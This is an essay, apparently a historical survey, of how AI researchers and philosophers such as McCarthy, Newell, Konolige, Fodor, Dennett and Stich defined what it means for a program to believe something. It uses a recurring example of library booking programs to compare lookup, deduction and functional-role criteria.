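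In *Ascriptionism*, notes he wrote at the end of that year, McCarthy (1983) described a child who says of his dog, "Fido thinks the bone is in my left hand." The child has no definition of belief, but he attributes one to the dog because it helps him make sense of what the dog does, much as a physicist attributes momentum to a moving body. The belief is also more stable than the child's idea of how the dog acquired it or his prediction of what the dog will do next. McCarthy had made the same point about the bank balance eleven years earlier.

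McCarthy wrote that most philosophers and psychologists who study belief are looking for a sentence of the form "P believes p if and only if E". He thought the search was fruitless. People asked for such a sentence are puzzled at first and then give answers that are easy to refute. He also suspected that nobody applies the concept consistently. He reported no experiment, but he guessed that an experimenter could probably make a child's verdict about a belief depend on something that had just happened, even though the child would later agree that it was irrelevant.

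McCarthy called his alternative ascriptionism. On this view, a thing has beliefs only in the sense that attributing beliefs to it is useful. He thought researchers should study how beliefs combine with wants and intentions in common situations where almost everyone agrees, and he described trying to find the exact limits of the concept as "useless pedantry".

This conflicts with the 1979 formula, under which a machine believes whatever all the good predicates agree on, if we take the formula as a complete definition. In 1983 McCarthy still recommended second-order definitions, but to describe what different people's attributions have in common. His advice suits a programmer, who can choose clear cases to work on, but it is less helpful for deciding whether a particular machine lied, because the machines people argue about are rarely clear cases.

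## 1970s–1980s: Machine belief as what a database holds or returns

For a programmer of the 1970s, the clearest case of a machine with beliefs was a program that kept its facts in a list. Many AI programs stored entries such as CLOSED(BRANCH, MONDAY) in a database and looked them up whenever they answered a question or made a plan. Programming languages such as Planner and Conniver had built-in databases. If such a program refused a booking, its programmer could print the database and find the entry that caused the refusal.

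Allen Newell (1981), in *The Knowledge Level*, described how he and his colleagues in AI talked about such programs. If a system had a data structure that represented something, and could use it, they said that the system had the knowledge in that structure. The computer scientist Robert Hadley, in *The Many Uses of 'Belief' in AI*, reports that researchers also came to call the statements in a database the system's beliefs. This way of talking suggests a criterion:

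the program believes p in state s ↔ p is in the program's store in state s.

Anyone can apply this test. The search always ends, and two technicians who search the same memory get the same result. For a program that stores sentences, the test is one of the rules that McCarthy meant B(s,p) to cover.

Hadley calls this the syntactic theory, because it identifies a belief with a sentence and ignores any meaning the sentence shares with others. On this theory, a program that stores "Mary has a brother" does not believe that Mary has a male sibling. Some researchers cared only about a database's content, not its wording. For them, Hadley says, a system believes a sentence if and only if its database contains that sentence or a logically equivalent one.

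This change solves little beyond differences in wording. Suppose a program stores only the sentence "The branch is closed on Mondays and has a car park." That sentence is not equivalent to "The branch is closed on Mondays", so under the new rule the program does not believe this. The rule also counts too many things as beliefs. All truths of logic are equivalent to one another, so under the rule a program that stores "The branch is open or it is not open" believes every one of them, however long or hard to prove.

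### A database for someone else's beliefs

Programs also had to reason about what people know. Newell discusses an example of McCarthy's in which a program is given three facts: Mary has the same telephone number as Mike, Pat knows Mike's number, and Pat dialled it. The program should conclude that Pat dialled Mary's number, but not that Pat knows Mary's number, because Pat may not know that Mary and Mike share one. A natural solution is to give Pat a separate database. The program keeps the fact about the shared number in its own database and leaves it out of Pat's, so it does not conclude that Pat knows Mary's number.

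Robert Moore (1977), in *Reasoning About Knowledge and Action*, criticised this database approach. It breaks down when the program has incomplete information about someone. Suppose it learns that Pat either believes p, that a meeting is on Monday, or believes q, that it is on Tuesday, but not which. It cannot put p in Pat's database, since Pat may believe q, and it cannot put q there for the same reason. Nor can it put in "p or q". That would record that Pat believes the meeting is on one of the two days, which could be true if Pat had no idea which. Writing B for "Pat believes", the program has to distinguish

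B(p) ∨ B(q) from B(p ∨ q).

The program could keep two databases for Pat, one for each possibility, but with ten independent uncertainties of this kind it would need 1,024 (2¹⁰). Newell mentions that it is even harder to record that Pat does *not* know a number. Leaving the number out of Pat's database isn't enough, because the program also leaves out everything it has no information about.

Newell thought these problems had little to do with knowledge. Someone who knows only that the inside of a box is red or blue has the same trouble drawing it. The program should store a description of Pat's database, such as "it contains p or it contains q", instead of trying to copy it. This is a good answer to the claim that Pat's beliefs cannot be a database. But Moore's practical point still holds, because the program now needs a language for making statements about what Pat believes.

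Moore's own language was a logic based on possible worlds, or ways things might be. Pat believes a statement if it is true in every world consistent with Pat's beliefs. If the only such worlds are one where the meeting is on Monday (p) and one where it is on Tuesday (q), then B(p ∨ q) is true and B(p) ∨ B(q) is false, which is the correct result.

### Believing every consequence

This solution wrongly implies that people believe everything that follows logically from their beliefs, a problem philosophers call logical omniscience. If q follows logically from p, then q is true in every world where p is true. So if p is true in every world that Pat's beliefs leave open, q is too, and Pat believes it. For example, the rules of chess determine whether White can always force a win, so Pat would know the answer on learning the rules, although no beginner does.

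In *Computational models of belief and the semantics of belief sentences*, Moore and Hendrix (1982) went back to treating believers as computational systems, and argued that this avoided some of the difficulties with possible worlds. They blamed those difficulties on a confusion between what makes a sentence true and what a competent speaker knows about its meaning. For example, a library visitor may be competent to say "The program believes that the branch is closed" without knowing anything about computer memory, yet a fact about the program's memory could still make her remark true. If they are right, nobody can reject a computational account of belief just because ordinary speakers have never heard of it. However, their argument does not show that the relevant fact is whether the memory contains a certain sentence.

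In 1984 Hector Levesque distinguished explicit beliefs from implicit ones, which include everything that follows logically from the explicit beliefs. Explicit beliefs include only some of those consequences. To separate the two, Levesque replaced possible worlds with "situations", which may support the truth of a sentence, its falsity, neither or both. Someone explicitly believes a sentence if every situation they consider supports its truth.

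To see how this blocks an inference, let N mean that the branch is northern and C that it is closed on Mondays, and take someone who explicitly believes

N and ¬N ∨ C.

The second sentence, that the branch is not northern or is closed, is equivalent in standard logic to "if N then C". A situation can support both the truth and the falsity of N. Such a situation supports the first sentence because N is true in it, and the second because ¬N is also true in it, but it need not support C. So someone can explicitly believe both sentences while believing C only implicitly.

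Many logics of explicit belief cannot predict an inference that people make all the time. Kaplan and Schubert (2000), in *A computational model of belief*, object that anyone who believes that Fido is a terrier and that terriers are dogs clearly believes that Fido is a dog. Levesque's logic also predicts beliefs that few people have ever entertained, because any situation that supports C supports "C or D" for every D. In his logic, someone who explicitly believes that the branch is closed on Mondays also explicitly believes that it is closed on Mondays or the moon is made of cheese. Kaplan and Schubert conclude that which inferences come easily depends on the mechanism a believer uses, and they see no reason why a simple rule about meaning should describe that mechanism.

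### Konolige's deduction model

Kurt Konolige (1984), in *A Deduction Model Of Belief and Its Logics*, had already included the mechanism in the definition. He gave each agent a base set of sentences and a set of deduction rules, and counted as its beliefs everything the rules could derive from the base. With base set Δ and rules R,

the agent believes p ↔ Δ ⊢_R p,

where ⊢_R means "p is derivable using the rules R". In the library's inference program, the base is the general rule about northern branches and the record that this branch is one. By Konolige's definition, the program believes that the branch is closed on Mondays even when nobody has asked and the sentence appears nowhere in its memory.

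The rules need not be logically complete, so an agent can fail to believe something that follows from its beliefs. A program might have a rule for inferring C from "if N then C" and N (modus ponens), but none for inferring ¬N from "if N then C" and ¬C. If it believed that northern branches are closed on Mondays and was told that a branch is open on Mondays, it would not conclude that the branch is not northern. Konolige summarised this work in a shorter paper, included in a research project's final report, *Knowledge Representation and Natural-Language Semantics* (Moore 1985). He gives two other reasons there why an agent may miss a consequence. The agent may decide that some of its beliefs are irrelevant to the question, or its strategy may stop it early to save time and memory.

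Stopping early is awkward for the model, because the definition counts everything the rules can derive, however long it takes. Konolige's solution was to write the limit into the rules themselves. A chess program that looks only a few moves ahead, for instance, has rules that work only down to a certain depth in the tree of possible moves, and it applies them as often as it can. Modus ponens can have a limit too. Label each base sentence with depth 0, and let the rule be

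from p at depth m and p → q at depth n, derive q at depth max(m,n) + 1, provided that this is no more than k.

Suppose the depth limit k is 2 and the base contains p₀, p₀ → p₁, p₁ → p₂ and p₂ → p₃. The agent derives p₁ at depth 1 and p₂ at depth 2. It does not believe p₃, which would require depth 3. Its beliefs are still definite, because it always draws every conclusion within the limit, no matter what else it is working on.

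Konolige called this a local limit. A global limit is harder to deal with. Suppose the program may take only 100 steps in total to work on two questions. Whether it reaches p₂ may depend on how many steps it spends on the other question and which question it starts with. Two copies with the same base and rules could give different answers. Konolige wrote that researchers then have to distinguish base beliefs from beliefs that take effort to infer, and that a language with a single symbol for belief is no longer adequate. "S believes p" leaves out how much work S had to do, or would have to do, to reach p.

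### Newell's knowledge level

Newell proposed a different solution in 1980, in the first presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. He wanted to define what a system knows without mentioning its sentences or rules at all. (AI researchers, he explained, call it knowledge even when it may be wrong, so a philosopher would call it belief.)

Engineers describe a computer at several levels, such as circuits, logic gates and programs. Newell added a "knowledge level" above programs. At this level a system has only goals, possible actions and knowledge, and it follows a principle of rationality: if it knows that an action will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action. Its knowledge is whatever an observer can attribute to it so that its behaviour follows from this principle. Newell emphasised that this defines knowledge by what it does, not by any physical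 structure.

He argued that no finite list could contain everything a good chess player knows about a position. One could go on indefinitely asking whether the queen can take the pawn, whether it could do so next move, or whether it could if the bishop moved. A table of every fact about which action serves which goal in which circumstances would have to be infinite. A player instead works out the entries as they become relevant, using a stored position and a process that operates on it.

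Newell considered the objection that a player and a chess position are both finite. He replied that an observer who knows nothing about the player's reasoning cannot set a limit in advance on what the player will notice. That is true, but it reflects the observer's ignorance more than anything about the player. Newell admitted that someone with a model of the player's inner workings might be able to predict which facts it could use.

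Newell also accepted logical omniscience, meaning that a system that stores some logical sentences knows, at the knowledge level, everything that follows from them. He accepted this because he saw the knowledge level as only an approximation, and he agreed that there were "whole meadows of counterexamples". The approximation is good at predicting that people can find their way to their own bedrooms, but poor at predicting whether someone remembers a telephone number they have just looked up, or what they can prove from unfamiliar axioms in a short time. Where it fails, he thought scientists should look at the level below, at how the system searches its memory and how long that takes.

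At the knowledge level, all five library programs know that the branch is closed on Mondays, because attributing that knowledge and the goal of serving visitors to each program correctly predicts what it does. Newell's slogan "Representation = Knowledge + Access" describes how they differ. The stored-record program has immediate access to the fact, the inference program has to apply a rule, and the outside-source program has to wait for a reply from head office.

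Newell's definition does not supply a test that works on one piece of behaviour, as one of his own examples shows. In Frank Stockton's story "The Lady or the Tiger?", a princess's lover must open one of two doors. Behind one is a tiger, and behind the other is a woman he will have to marry. The princess knows which is which, and nods towards one of them. Newell's point was that we could not work out which door she chose, even from a complete account of her knowledge, because she wants her lover to live but does not want to lose him to a rival. Similarly, a spectator who sees her nod cannot tell whether she believes the tiger is behind that door without knowing whether she would rather see him die or marry her rival.

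### Belief as the answer to an internal query

Kaplan and Schubert kept Konolige's idea that belief depends on a mechanism, but did not require the mechanism to use sentences and deduction rules. In their model, each agent has a "belief machine", which two functions describe. TELL(S,p) is the state the machine enters if it receives p while in state S. ASK(S,p) is "yes" or "no", and must always arrive in a finite time. The definition of belief is then

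the agent in state S believes p ↔ ASK(S,p) = yes.

The questions and facts are sentences, but the machine can store information in any form, including diagrams or algorithms. The agent itself queries its belief machine, so a person who says nothing or lies still has the belief.

Kaplan and Schubert wanted ASK to cover only what an agent can see to be true without conscious effort. Most people who can say whether Copenhagen is north of Rome will insist they have known it for a long time, even if they have never considered the question. But most people have to work out whether 97 is prime, and will then say they know it *now*. In the model, an agent can work such things out with reasoning abilities outside the belief machine, then add the result with TELL, which changes its beliefs.

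The paper focuses particularly on how one agent can work out another's beliefs by simulation. If Mary sees dark clouds and hears thunder, you can imagine learning the same things, notice that you would expect rain, and conclude that she does too. The paper proves that this method is reliable if everyone has the same kind of belief machine and the machine meets three conditions, one of which is that telling it something it already believes gives it no new beliefs.

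A simple limit on inference breaks that condition. Suppose a library program stores three sentences: this branch is northern; if it is northern, it is closed on Mondays; if it is closed on Mondays, no caretaker comes in on Mondays. Its ASK function makes at most one inference. It returns yes for "The branch is closed on Mondays", which takes one step, and no for "No caretaker comes in on Mondays", which takes two. If a user then tells the program that the branch is closed on Mondays, which it already believes, it stores that sentence. The caretaker question now takes only one step, so the program gains a new belief. Somebody who simulated the program by starting with its *beliefs* instead of its stored sentences would wrongly conclude that it had believed from the start that no caretaker comes in on Mondays.

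Kaplan and Schubert's definition fits four of the library's programs easily, because each can compute "yes" from its own state. The outside-source program is harder, because ASK has to give the same answer whenever the machine is in the same state, but this program's answer also depends on the computer at head office. We can solve this by counting that computer as part of the machine, but the model has no rule for deciding whether we should, or which part of any other program is its belief machine. The designer therefore has to specify ASK before we can apply the definition.

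### Three definitions and five programs

Let p be "This branch is closed on Mondays". These theories suggest three ways to define what it takes for a library program to believe p. First, a search of its memory finds p. Second, it can derive p from what it stores. Third, at least one of the five routes that the library's programmers used yields p. The table shows how the programs do under each definition.

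| Version | Search finds p | Program can derive p | A listed route yields p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored record | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inference | No | Yes | Yes |
| Calculation | No | Only if subtraction counts as derivation | Yes |
| Built-in procedure | No | No | Yes |
| Outside source | No | No | Yes |

The first definition excludes four programs that answer "closed" and refuse Monday bookings as reliably as the one it accepts. Anyone who says that only the stored-record program has the belief has to explain what the others lack. The staff can correct the calculation program by changing two times in a table, which changes both its answers and its bookings. The table contains numbers instead of an English sentence, but this makes no difference to anyone who uses or maintains it.

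The second definition also covers the inference program. It covers the calculation program too if we treat its subtraction as a deduction and add a premise that a branch with no opening hours is closed. It leaves out the program with the built-in procedure, which has no premises about opening days. It also leaves out the outside-source program, because nothing about Mondays can be deduced from the network address that program holds.

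Adding a description of the code does not rescue the second definition. The technician can derive p from "The routine lists hours only for Tuesday to Sunday" and "A day without hours is a day when the branch is closed", but the program does not use these premises. If a program believed whatever follows from a correct description of its code, every program would believe a great deal about itself, including how many lines of code it has and what it would do with every possible input.

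The third definition gives the right result for all five programs, because its list consists of the routes their programmers used. Then a sixth programmer writes a version that stores a photograph of the sign on the library door and reads the sign each time someone asks. A seventh trains a small neural network on ten years of bookings, and it learns to refuse Monday bookings. Neither program uses a listed route, so neither believes p under this definition. We could add both routes to the list, but an eighth programmer may use a route that isn't on it.

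A long list would not matter much if we could tell what belongs on it. We add a route, such as the photograph or the neural network, when its result has the functional role of a belief that the branch is closed on Mondays, which means that it determines what the program tells visitors and which bookings it accepts. Producing the sentence is not enough. A routine that prints sample sentences to test the printer might happen to print p, but nobody would add it to the list. Because we use the role to decide what goes on the list, the belief is defined by the role rather than by the list.

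Even the simplest lookup test depends on the role a stored sentence plays. According to the syntactic theory, an agent believes the sentences in its "belief base". Hadley points out that this looks circular, because "belief" appears in the definition. To avoid the circle, he suggests distinguishing the belief base from the rest of memory by what the agent does with its contents. A sentence is in the belief base if the agent is willing to use it as a premise when it plans its actions, unless it wants to conceal what it believes. *SL* (Chalupsky and Shapiro, 1994) deals with the same problem in its design for an artificial agent called Cassie. Some of the expressions in Cassie's memory are left over from questions she has considered, so a flag marks the ones she believes. The flag is useful only because the rest of the system treats flagged expressions differently.

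A defender of the list could consistently close it at five items and accept the consequences, but the criterion would then be useless for new programs, which are the ones people most need it for. The defender might instead say that the list happens to be right about every program built so far. Even if that were true, the list would no more define belief than a list of every material clockmakers have used would define a clock.

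The role is still imprecise, and people can disagree about which of its connections are essential. But their disagreement is about what the program can do with the information, so searching its memory for a sentence will not settle it.

### Asking the program

All five versions answer "closed", so we might stop looking for routes and say that a program believes p if and only if it answers yes when someone asks whether p. This definition also covers the photograph and the neural network, but the same program, in the same state, can give different answers depending on how someone asks.

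Whether a program returns an answer can depend on how much time it is given. A program might test whether 97 is prime by dividing it by each prime number up to its square root, which is just under 10. It has to try 2, 3, 5 and 7, and finds a remainder every time. If we give it time for four divisions, it returns yes. If we stop it after three, it returns no answer, though its memory and code are the same in both tests. Any time limit written into the definition of belief would be arbitrary, and two testers who chose different limits would attribute different beliefs to the same machine. Konolige's remark about global limits suggests a better approach, in which testers report how much time or effort the program needed for each answer and let others decide how much is too much for their purposes.

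The result of a test also depends on its wording. The stored-record program searches for a sentence about Monday, so it may not answer a visitor who asks whether the branch opens on the first working day of the week. If the tester allows only one wording, the test will miss beliefs because of the program's limited vocabulary. If she allows every wording with the same meaning, she has to decide which wordings those are. Hadley's survey shows that researchers disagree about this. Some hold that "p or q" and "q or p" always express the same belief, while others hesitate to say this of any two different sentences. Hadley adds that almost any logic instructor has had students who believe "p or q" but not the logically equivalent "It is not the case that p and q are both false".

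Asking a question can also create the belief. Suppose the programmer changes the library's inference program so that it keeps its conclusions instead of discarding them. A search of its memory then finds p only after the first question. Anyone who thinks that belief requires a stored sentence has to say that the test produced the belief it was supposed to detect. Kaplan and Schubert's example of 97 illustrates that this can happen with people too. Someone who says "yes" after a few seconds' thought has the belief now, but the answer does not show that they had it before being asked.

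One reply is to define belief by what the program *would* answer if asked. A program that nobody queries can then still have beliefs. But this definition leaves open which question the program would have to answer, how long it would have, and whether an answer it had to work out counts.

### Where a lookup test works

A lookup test can work very well for a machine whose design someone knows. Hadley notes that some people adopted the syntactic theory as a practical way to build programs that make plans, not as an analysis of the ordinary concept of belief. A robot that can interpret the sentences in its belief base and apply them to the world can plan successfully, even if other agents would represent the same plans differently. Hadley adds that the robot will have trouble communicating if it cannot conceive of that difference.

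The library can use the test in the same way. Suppose the stored-record program turned down a reader's booking for Monday 3 March, when the branch was specially open. A technician can search a backup of the program's memory from that date. If it contains "The branch is closed on Mondays" and no exception for that day, she can say that the program believed the branch would be closed. This explains the refusal and shows the technician what to correct. Nobody will be misled if she writes in the manual that, for this program, "believes" means "has in its memory".

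The lookup gives the right answer about this program because the program's design meets three conditions. Whatever the program says or does about opening days depends on a sentence in its memory, so it cannot have a belief about them without a record. It uses every sentence there when it answers questions and accepts bookings, so everything recorded is also believed. Each fact can be written in only one way, so a search for one wording is enough. Chalupsky and Shapiro built a similar rule into Cassie's language, in which no two expressions may stand for the same thing. They admit the drawback that "P and Q" and "Q and P" count as different propositions, although there is a good case that they are the same.

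While these conditions hold, the technician can use the test on any copy of the same version and for any fact about opening days that the store can express. It will settle whether the program believed something on a particular date and whether two copies disagree. She knows the conditions from the program's design, not from running the test, and a programmer can change that design. If a later version looks up holiday closures in a table of dates, it will refuse bookings for Christmas Day even though a search for "closed on Christmas Day" finds nothing. Someone relying on the old manual would conclude that the program had no belief about Christmas and would look for the cause of the refusals in the wrong place.

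## 1980s–1990s: Beliefs without a stored sentence, and stored sentences without a belief

A technician who finds no sentence about Christmas Day in the library's program can still find the table of holidays. In 1977 Daniel Dennett described a chess program that seemed to contain no record, in any form, of a belief attributed to it. A rival program's designer had told him that this program "thinks it should get its queen out early", which was useful to know because an opponent could then count on chasing the queen around the board. Yet Dennett wrote that nothing in the program meant anything like "I should get my queen out early".

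Dennett told the story in a review of Jerry Fodor's book *The Language of Thought*. Fodor held that people think in an inner language, and that a belief is a relation to a sentence in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* gives his theory of belief in roughly this form:

X believes p ↔ there is a representation S such that S means p and S is in X's belief box.

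The "belief box" is a metaphor for the functional role of a belief, so even on Fodor's theory, finding S somewhere inside X would not show that X believes p. Dennett's example challenges the other half of the claim, that every belief has a representation that states it.

### Fodor's reply

In 1987 Fodor restricted his theory to "core cases", in which a belief causes something in a train of thought. His slogan was "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation". *On Being Inexplicit* (Chandler, 2000) explains the restriction with Fodor's comparison to water. People once called many different liquids water, and chemists then found that these liquids quenched thirst because of the H₂O in them. Similarly, Fodor expected psychologists to find that explanations in terms of beliefs work because of explicit representations.

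The restriction does not answer the example of the chess program, whose supposed belief does seem to affect its moves. So Fodor also distinguished representations from the rules for handling them. The program represents the positions of the pieces and follows rules for working on those representations, but it need not represent the rules. Aydede, in *Language of Thought Hypothesis*, adds that no computer could represent all its rules explicitly. If it had to read a sentence before following any rule, it would need another rule for reading and applying that sentence, and so on without end. Since the chess program never reads a rule about bringing out its queen, Fodor's theory gives no reason to expect one in its memory.

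This protects the theory, but Fodor has to deny that the designer's remark describes a belief that causes the program's moves. Whether that is reasonable depends on where the habit comes from, which Dennett did not explain.

### Where the queen habit could come from

In *Inexplicit Information*, Cummins (1986) imagined several programs that all bring their queens out early. One has a rule that sets the goal of moving out whichever piece the program currently rates highest. The rule usually applies early in the game, when that piece is the queen, so the program writes the goal "deploy the queen" into its memory as it plays. Someone looking for this goal could find it in the memory at the right moment, but not in the code. Cummins thought this case too easy to be the one Dennett meant.

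In another program, the habit comes from the order in which it considers moves. It starts with its lowest-rated pieces and turns to a higher-rated piece only if it finds no acceptable move for the lower ones. The program favours aggressive moves, and few are available at the start of a game, so it rejects the moves of its lesser pieces and gets to the queen much too soon. The designer might expect the order to keep the queen at home.

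A program's habit of bringing its queen out early could also depend on the opponent. Suppose the program uses weak tactics for controlling the centre of the board, and good opponents exploit them by threatening its knights, which it can then protect only with its queen. Cummins compares this case to directions to his house that end "opposite the blue Chevy station wagon". Nobody could work out the address from the directions, because they rely on where people park. He thinks it is misleading to say that this program wants its queen out early, since that is the opponent's goal.

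Finally, the code might contain the instruction "If it is early in the game then deploy the queen". Cummins denies that the program has the belief even here, although its programmer presumably did. The program carries out the instruction much as a rubber band stretches when pulled. By contrast, it can use its representations of the pieces' positions as premises in reasoning and, if it can learn, check them against evidence. Cummins takes these uses to be marks of belief, and the program does neither with the instruction.

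The designer's remark predicts what all these programs do against a strong player, but it is a poor guide to what they would do in other situations. Against a beginner who never threatens the knights, the program with the weak tactics would leave its queen on its starting square. A program that used "The queen should come out early" as a premise could also give this advice to a human player, or stop believing it after losing ten games that way. None of Cummins's programs can do either. So he is right that they lack something a believer would normally have, but it doesn't follow that only a stored sentence could provide it.

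Chandler suggests that the program has a tacit desire instead of a belief. He compares it to a fungus that strangles roundworms with a small loop when they rub against it. We naturally say that the fungus wants to eat the worm, though its only relevant inner state detects the rubbing. On his account, a system tacitly desires a goal if its behaviour has the function of bringing that goal about and no inner state represents it. "Desire" seems a better word than "belief" for a preference about where the queen should go. But the account doesn't fit the program that considers its pieces in order. Its designer chose that order to keep the queen at home, so bringing the queen out is a side effect of the behaviour rather than its function.

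### Zebras and overcoats

Almost everyone believes that zebras do not wear overcoats, though few people have ever thought about it. They also believe that zebras do not wear raincoats, pyjamas and so on without end, so nobody can have a separate sentence in the brain for each belief. Philosophers call a belief explicit if a person has stored an item that states it, and tacit if the person holds it without one. Fodor could allow for tacit beliefs because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he thought they play no part in anyone's reasoning until the question comes up.

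Dennett thought shared beliefs of this kind could still help to explain what people do. In one of his stories, a Frenchman called Jacques shoots his uncle in Trafalgar Square, Sherlock arrests him, Tom reads about it in the *Guardian* and Boris reads about it in *Pravda*. They learned of the crime in very different ways, but all four believe that a Frenchman has committed a murder in Trafalgar Square, and we can predict they will say so if asked. Chandler replies that they give the same answer only because each can work it out from what he has stored. That is probably true, but we can predict the answer without knowing what each man has stored.

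The simplest definition of tacit belief is that

x tacitly believes p ↔ x would agree to p if asked.

The philosopher William Lycan raised difficulties for this idea in a 1986 article. If you ask a very opinionated man about a tax he has never heard of, he makes up his mind on the spot and tells you that it is too high. He would have agreed if asked, but he had no opinion until then. A question can also lead someone to look for evidence. If you ask a man whether there is a spider on his collar, he will look down and may say yes, but he didn't believe it before you asked.

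Another approach says that people tacitly believe whatever follows from their explicit beliefs by an easy enough inference. Aydede mentions such a principle, citing Lycan. For example, someone who believes that wild animals do not wear clothes, that zebras are wild animals and that overcoats are clothes can infer that zebras do not wear overcoats. The opinionated man's view of the tax doesn't follow from anything he believed, so it no longer counts as a tacit belief. But we then have to decide how easy the inference must be, which was also the difficulty with Konolige's limits on deduction.

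In 1994 Robert Audi argued that many supposed tacit beliefs are not beliefs. He distinguished a dispositional belief, which a person already has and need only call to mind, from a disposition to believe, which is a readiness to form a new belief. Someone talking over the noise at a party may be disposed to believe that he is talking loudly, and would believe it as soon as he thought about it, but he may not believe it yet. Similarly, molten glass isn't brittle yet, though it will become brittle when it cools.

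Audi's distinction matters when a system fails to use what it has stored. Suppose the library's inference program also writes a newsletter, and the newsletter routine prints "Come and see us on Monday" without applying the rule about northern branches. The program would have derived the right answer if someone had asked about Monday, so on the "would agree if asked" definition it believed that the branch was closed and printed the opposite, which looks like a lie. On Audi's view, it had not yet formed the belief. This describes the mistake better, because the program never combined the two facts, and nothing it derived about Mondays affected what it printed.

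Even explicit belief is harder to define than it looks. According to Chandler, David Kirsh counted information as explicit only if a system can get at it in constant time, that is, in a time that doesn't grow with the amount of information. A program that checks an unsorted list one sentence at a time needs about 500 comparisons, on average, to find one sentence among 1,000, and about 500,000 to find one among a million. By Kirsh's standard, the sentence is in the list but is not explicit. Chandler doubts that this matters, since the information becomes explicit once the program has extracted and used it. Both men judge the sentence by how the program gets at it or uses it, so a technician who finds it in the list can't tell from that alone whether it is explicit.

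### Stored sentences that are not beliefs

The library's stored-record program might also contain the sentence "The branch is closed on Mondays" in an old newsletter that no part of the program opens, in a visitor's complaint kept as a quotation, or in a list of rumours that staff have marked as doubtful. If those were the only copies, the program would accept Monday bookings, and a search for the sentence would give a false hit.

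In *Beliefs as Mental Sentences*, the philosopher Stephen Stich (1983) used a thought experiment to work out what else a stored sentence needs to count as a belief. He imagined surgeons finding a tiny screen covered with sentences inside a man's head. If the sentences were the text of Gibbon's *Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire*, nobody would take them for his beliefs. They might instead match his beliefs perfectly, so that "There is an elephant in front of me" appears when an elephant arrives and vanishes when it leaves. Stich would still regard the sentences as a mere by-product of the man's beliefs if the surgeons could remove the screen without changing anything he thinks or does.

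Stich would think differently if a device used the sentences to draw conclusions. He imagines one that scans the screen, finds "All Italians love pasta" and "Sven is an Italian", and adds "Sven loves pasta". To check that the device uses the sentence about Sven's nationality, someone could cover that sentence and see whether the conclusion still appears.

The library's technician can do the same by hiding a sentence and trying to book a Monday. This is a better test than searching for the sentence, because it excludes the old newsletter and the quoted complaint. It can still miss a belief if the program keeps a spare copy of its records and switches to it when the first is incomplete, because hiding one sentence will then change nothing. She must also choose a booking that the sentence is relevant to. A record that the branch closes on 29 February may go unused for years, though the program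 may still be ready to use it.

A computer can also contain a record that only some of its programs use. If the chess program with the instruction about its queen runs on an ordinary computer, the instruction is probably in a file on the disk. Cummins points out that the chess program never reads this file. A different program, the interpreter, reads it to run the chess program. So the file represents the instruction to the interpreter, and finding the file is no evidence that the chess program has a belief about queens.

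Some representations exist only as steps in a calculation. Aydede gives the example of a computer that multiplies two numbers using strings of 1s and 0s. To multiply 6 by 7, it might add 6 to 12, store the result as 10010 (18 in binary), and then add 24 to get 42. We might say the machine believes that 6 times 7 is 42, but few of us would say it briefly had a belief about 18. Fodor's theory can exclude such cases by requiring a stored sentence to play the role of a belief for the whole system, not just for one of its parts.

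### Why labels don't help

A programmer might try to prevent false hits by keeping the real beliefs in a separate list called BELIEFS. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), the AI researcher Drew McDermott had warned against relying on such names, criticising colleagues who called parts of their programs things like UNDERSTAND and GOAL. In a passage quoted in *wishful mnemonics* (2023), he wrote that a researcher who calls the main loop of his program UNDERSTAND is begging the question "until proven innocent", and is most likely to mislead himself. McDermott advised the researcher to call the loop G0034 and see whether he could still convince anyone that it implemented some part of understanding.

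*Truly Part of You*, on Read the Sequences, describes another of McDermott's examples. Some programs represented the fact that happiness is a state of mind as IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND). If we rename the second term G1073, we get IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073). This looks far less impressive, but the computer can do exactly as much with it. We could rename HAPPINESS as well. The English words helped only the human reader, who already knew what happiness was.

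The library's technician could rename the BELIEFS list to G0052 throughout the code, and the program would work the same way. Like the flag on Cassie's beliefs, the entries matter only if the program uses them to decide what to say and do.

### What gives an entry its content

McDermott's test also raises the question of what makes CLOSED(BRANCH, MONDAY) an entry about a library and a day of the week once it is renamed G1(G2, G3).

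Stich uses his imaginary screen to show that the shape of the words can't determine what someone believes. He describes a German speaker whose screen shows "It's raining" whenever it starts to snow. The man opens his umbrella when "It's snowing" appears, but never when "It's raining" does. His screen also shows "Rain is white", and he expresses the belief that goes with "It's raining" by saying "Es schneit" (it is snowing). Stich concludes that he believes it is snowing. Saying that the man's brain uses a code in which "rain" stands for snow doesn't solve the problem, because a code is only a rule for matching words with inner states. We could just as well choose a code in which "rain" stands for sleet, so something else about the man has to make one code the right one.

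The same thing can happen with two ordinary programs. A motor-racing venue has several tracks, which it calls circuits, and a computerised lighting system. Both the program that takes bookings for the tracks and the program that controls the lights contain the string

CIRCUIT 4 CLOSED.

In the booking program, staff enter the string when workmen are resurfacing track 4, and the program then turns drivers away. In the lighting program, a sensor enters it when a switch completes an electrical circuit, and the program then expects the lamps to be on. The string means that nobody can use the track in the first program and that current can flow in the second. A search would find the same 16 characters in both. To find out what they mean, an engineer has to know what puts them there and what each program does with them.

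The way a program uses a sentence does not always determine what the sentence means, much as Putnam had argued about words with his Twin Earth thought experiment. If two library branches run identical copies of the stored-record program, the sentence "This branch is closed on Mondays" is about a different building in each, because each program is connected to a different part of the outside world. The sentence may therefore be true in one branch and false in the other.

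Fodor and Fred Dretske tried to explain content by causal connections. Very roughly, on their theories, a symbol means whatever reliably triggers it. Aydede contrasts these with theories on which a symbol gets its meaning from its relations to other symbols, and reports that nobody has resolved the difficulties of that approach. Causal theories have difficulties too. Suppose someone installed a library computer with its clock set a day slow, so that it has always registered "Monday" on Tuesdays. If "Monday" means whatever reliably triggers it, the program correctly believes that it is Tuesday. The staff will say that it wrongly believes it is Monday, because they use the word as other English speakers do and built the program to use it the same way.

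In *A Content Theory of Belief*, Stich combined several of these ideas. On his account, someone who says "Ben believes that the branch is closed" is comparing Ben's state with the one that would normally lead the speaker to say "The branch is closed". The two states can be alike in their causes and effects, in the other beliefs that surround them, and in what their terms refer to. How much each similarity matters depends on why we are asking, just as whether the Soviet Union was more like Canada or Cuba depends on whether we are comparing climate or politics.

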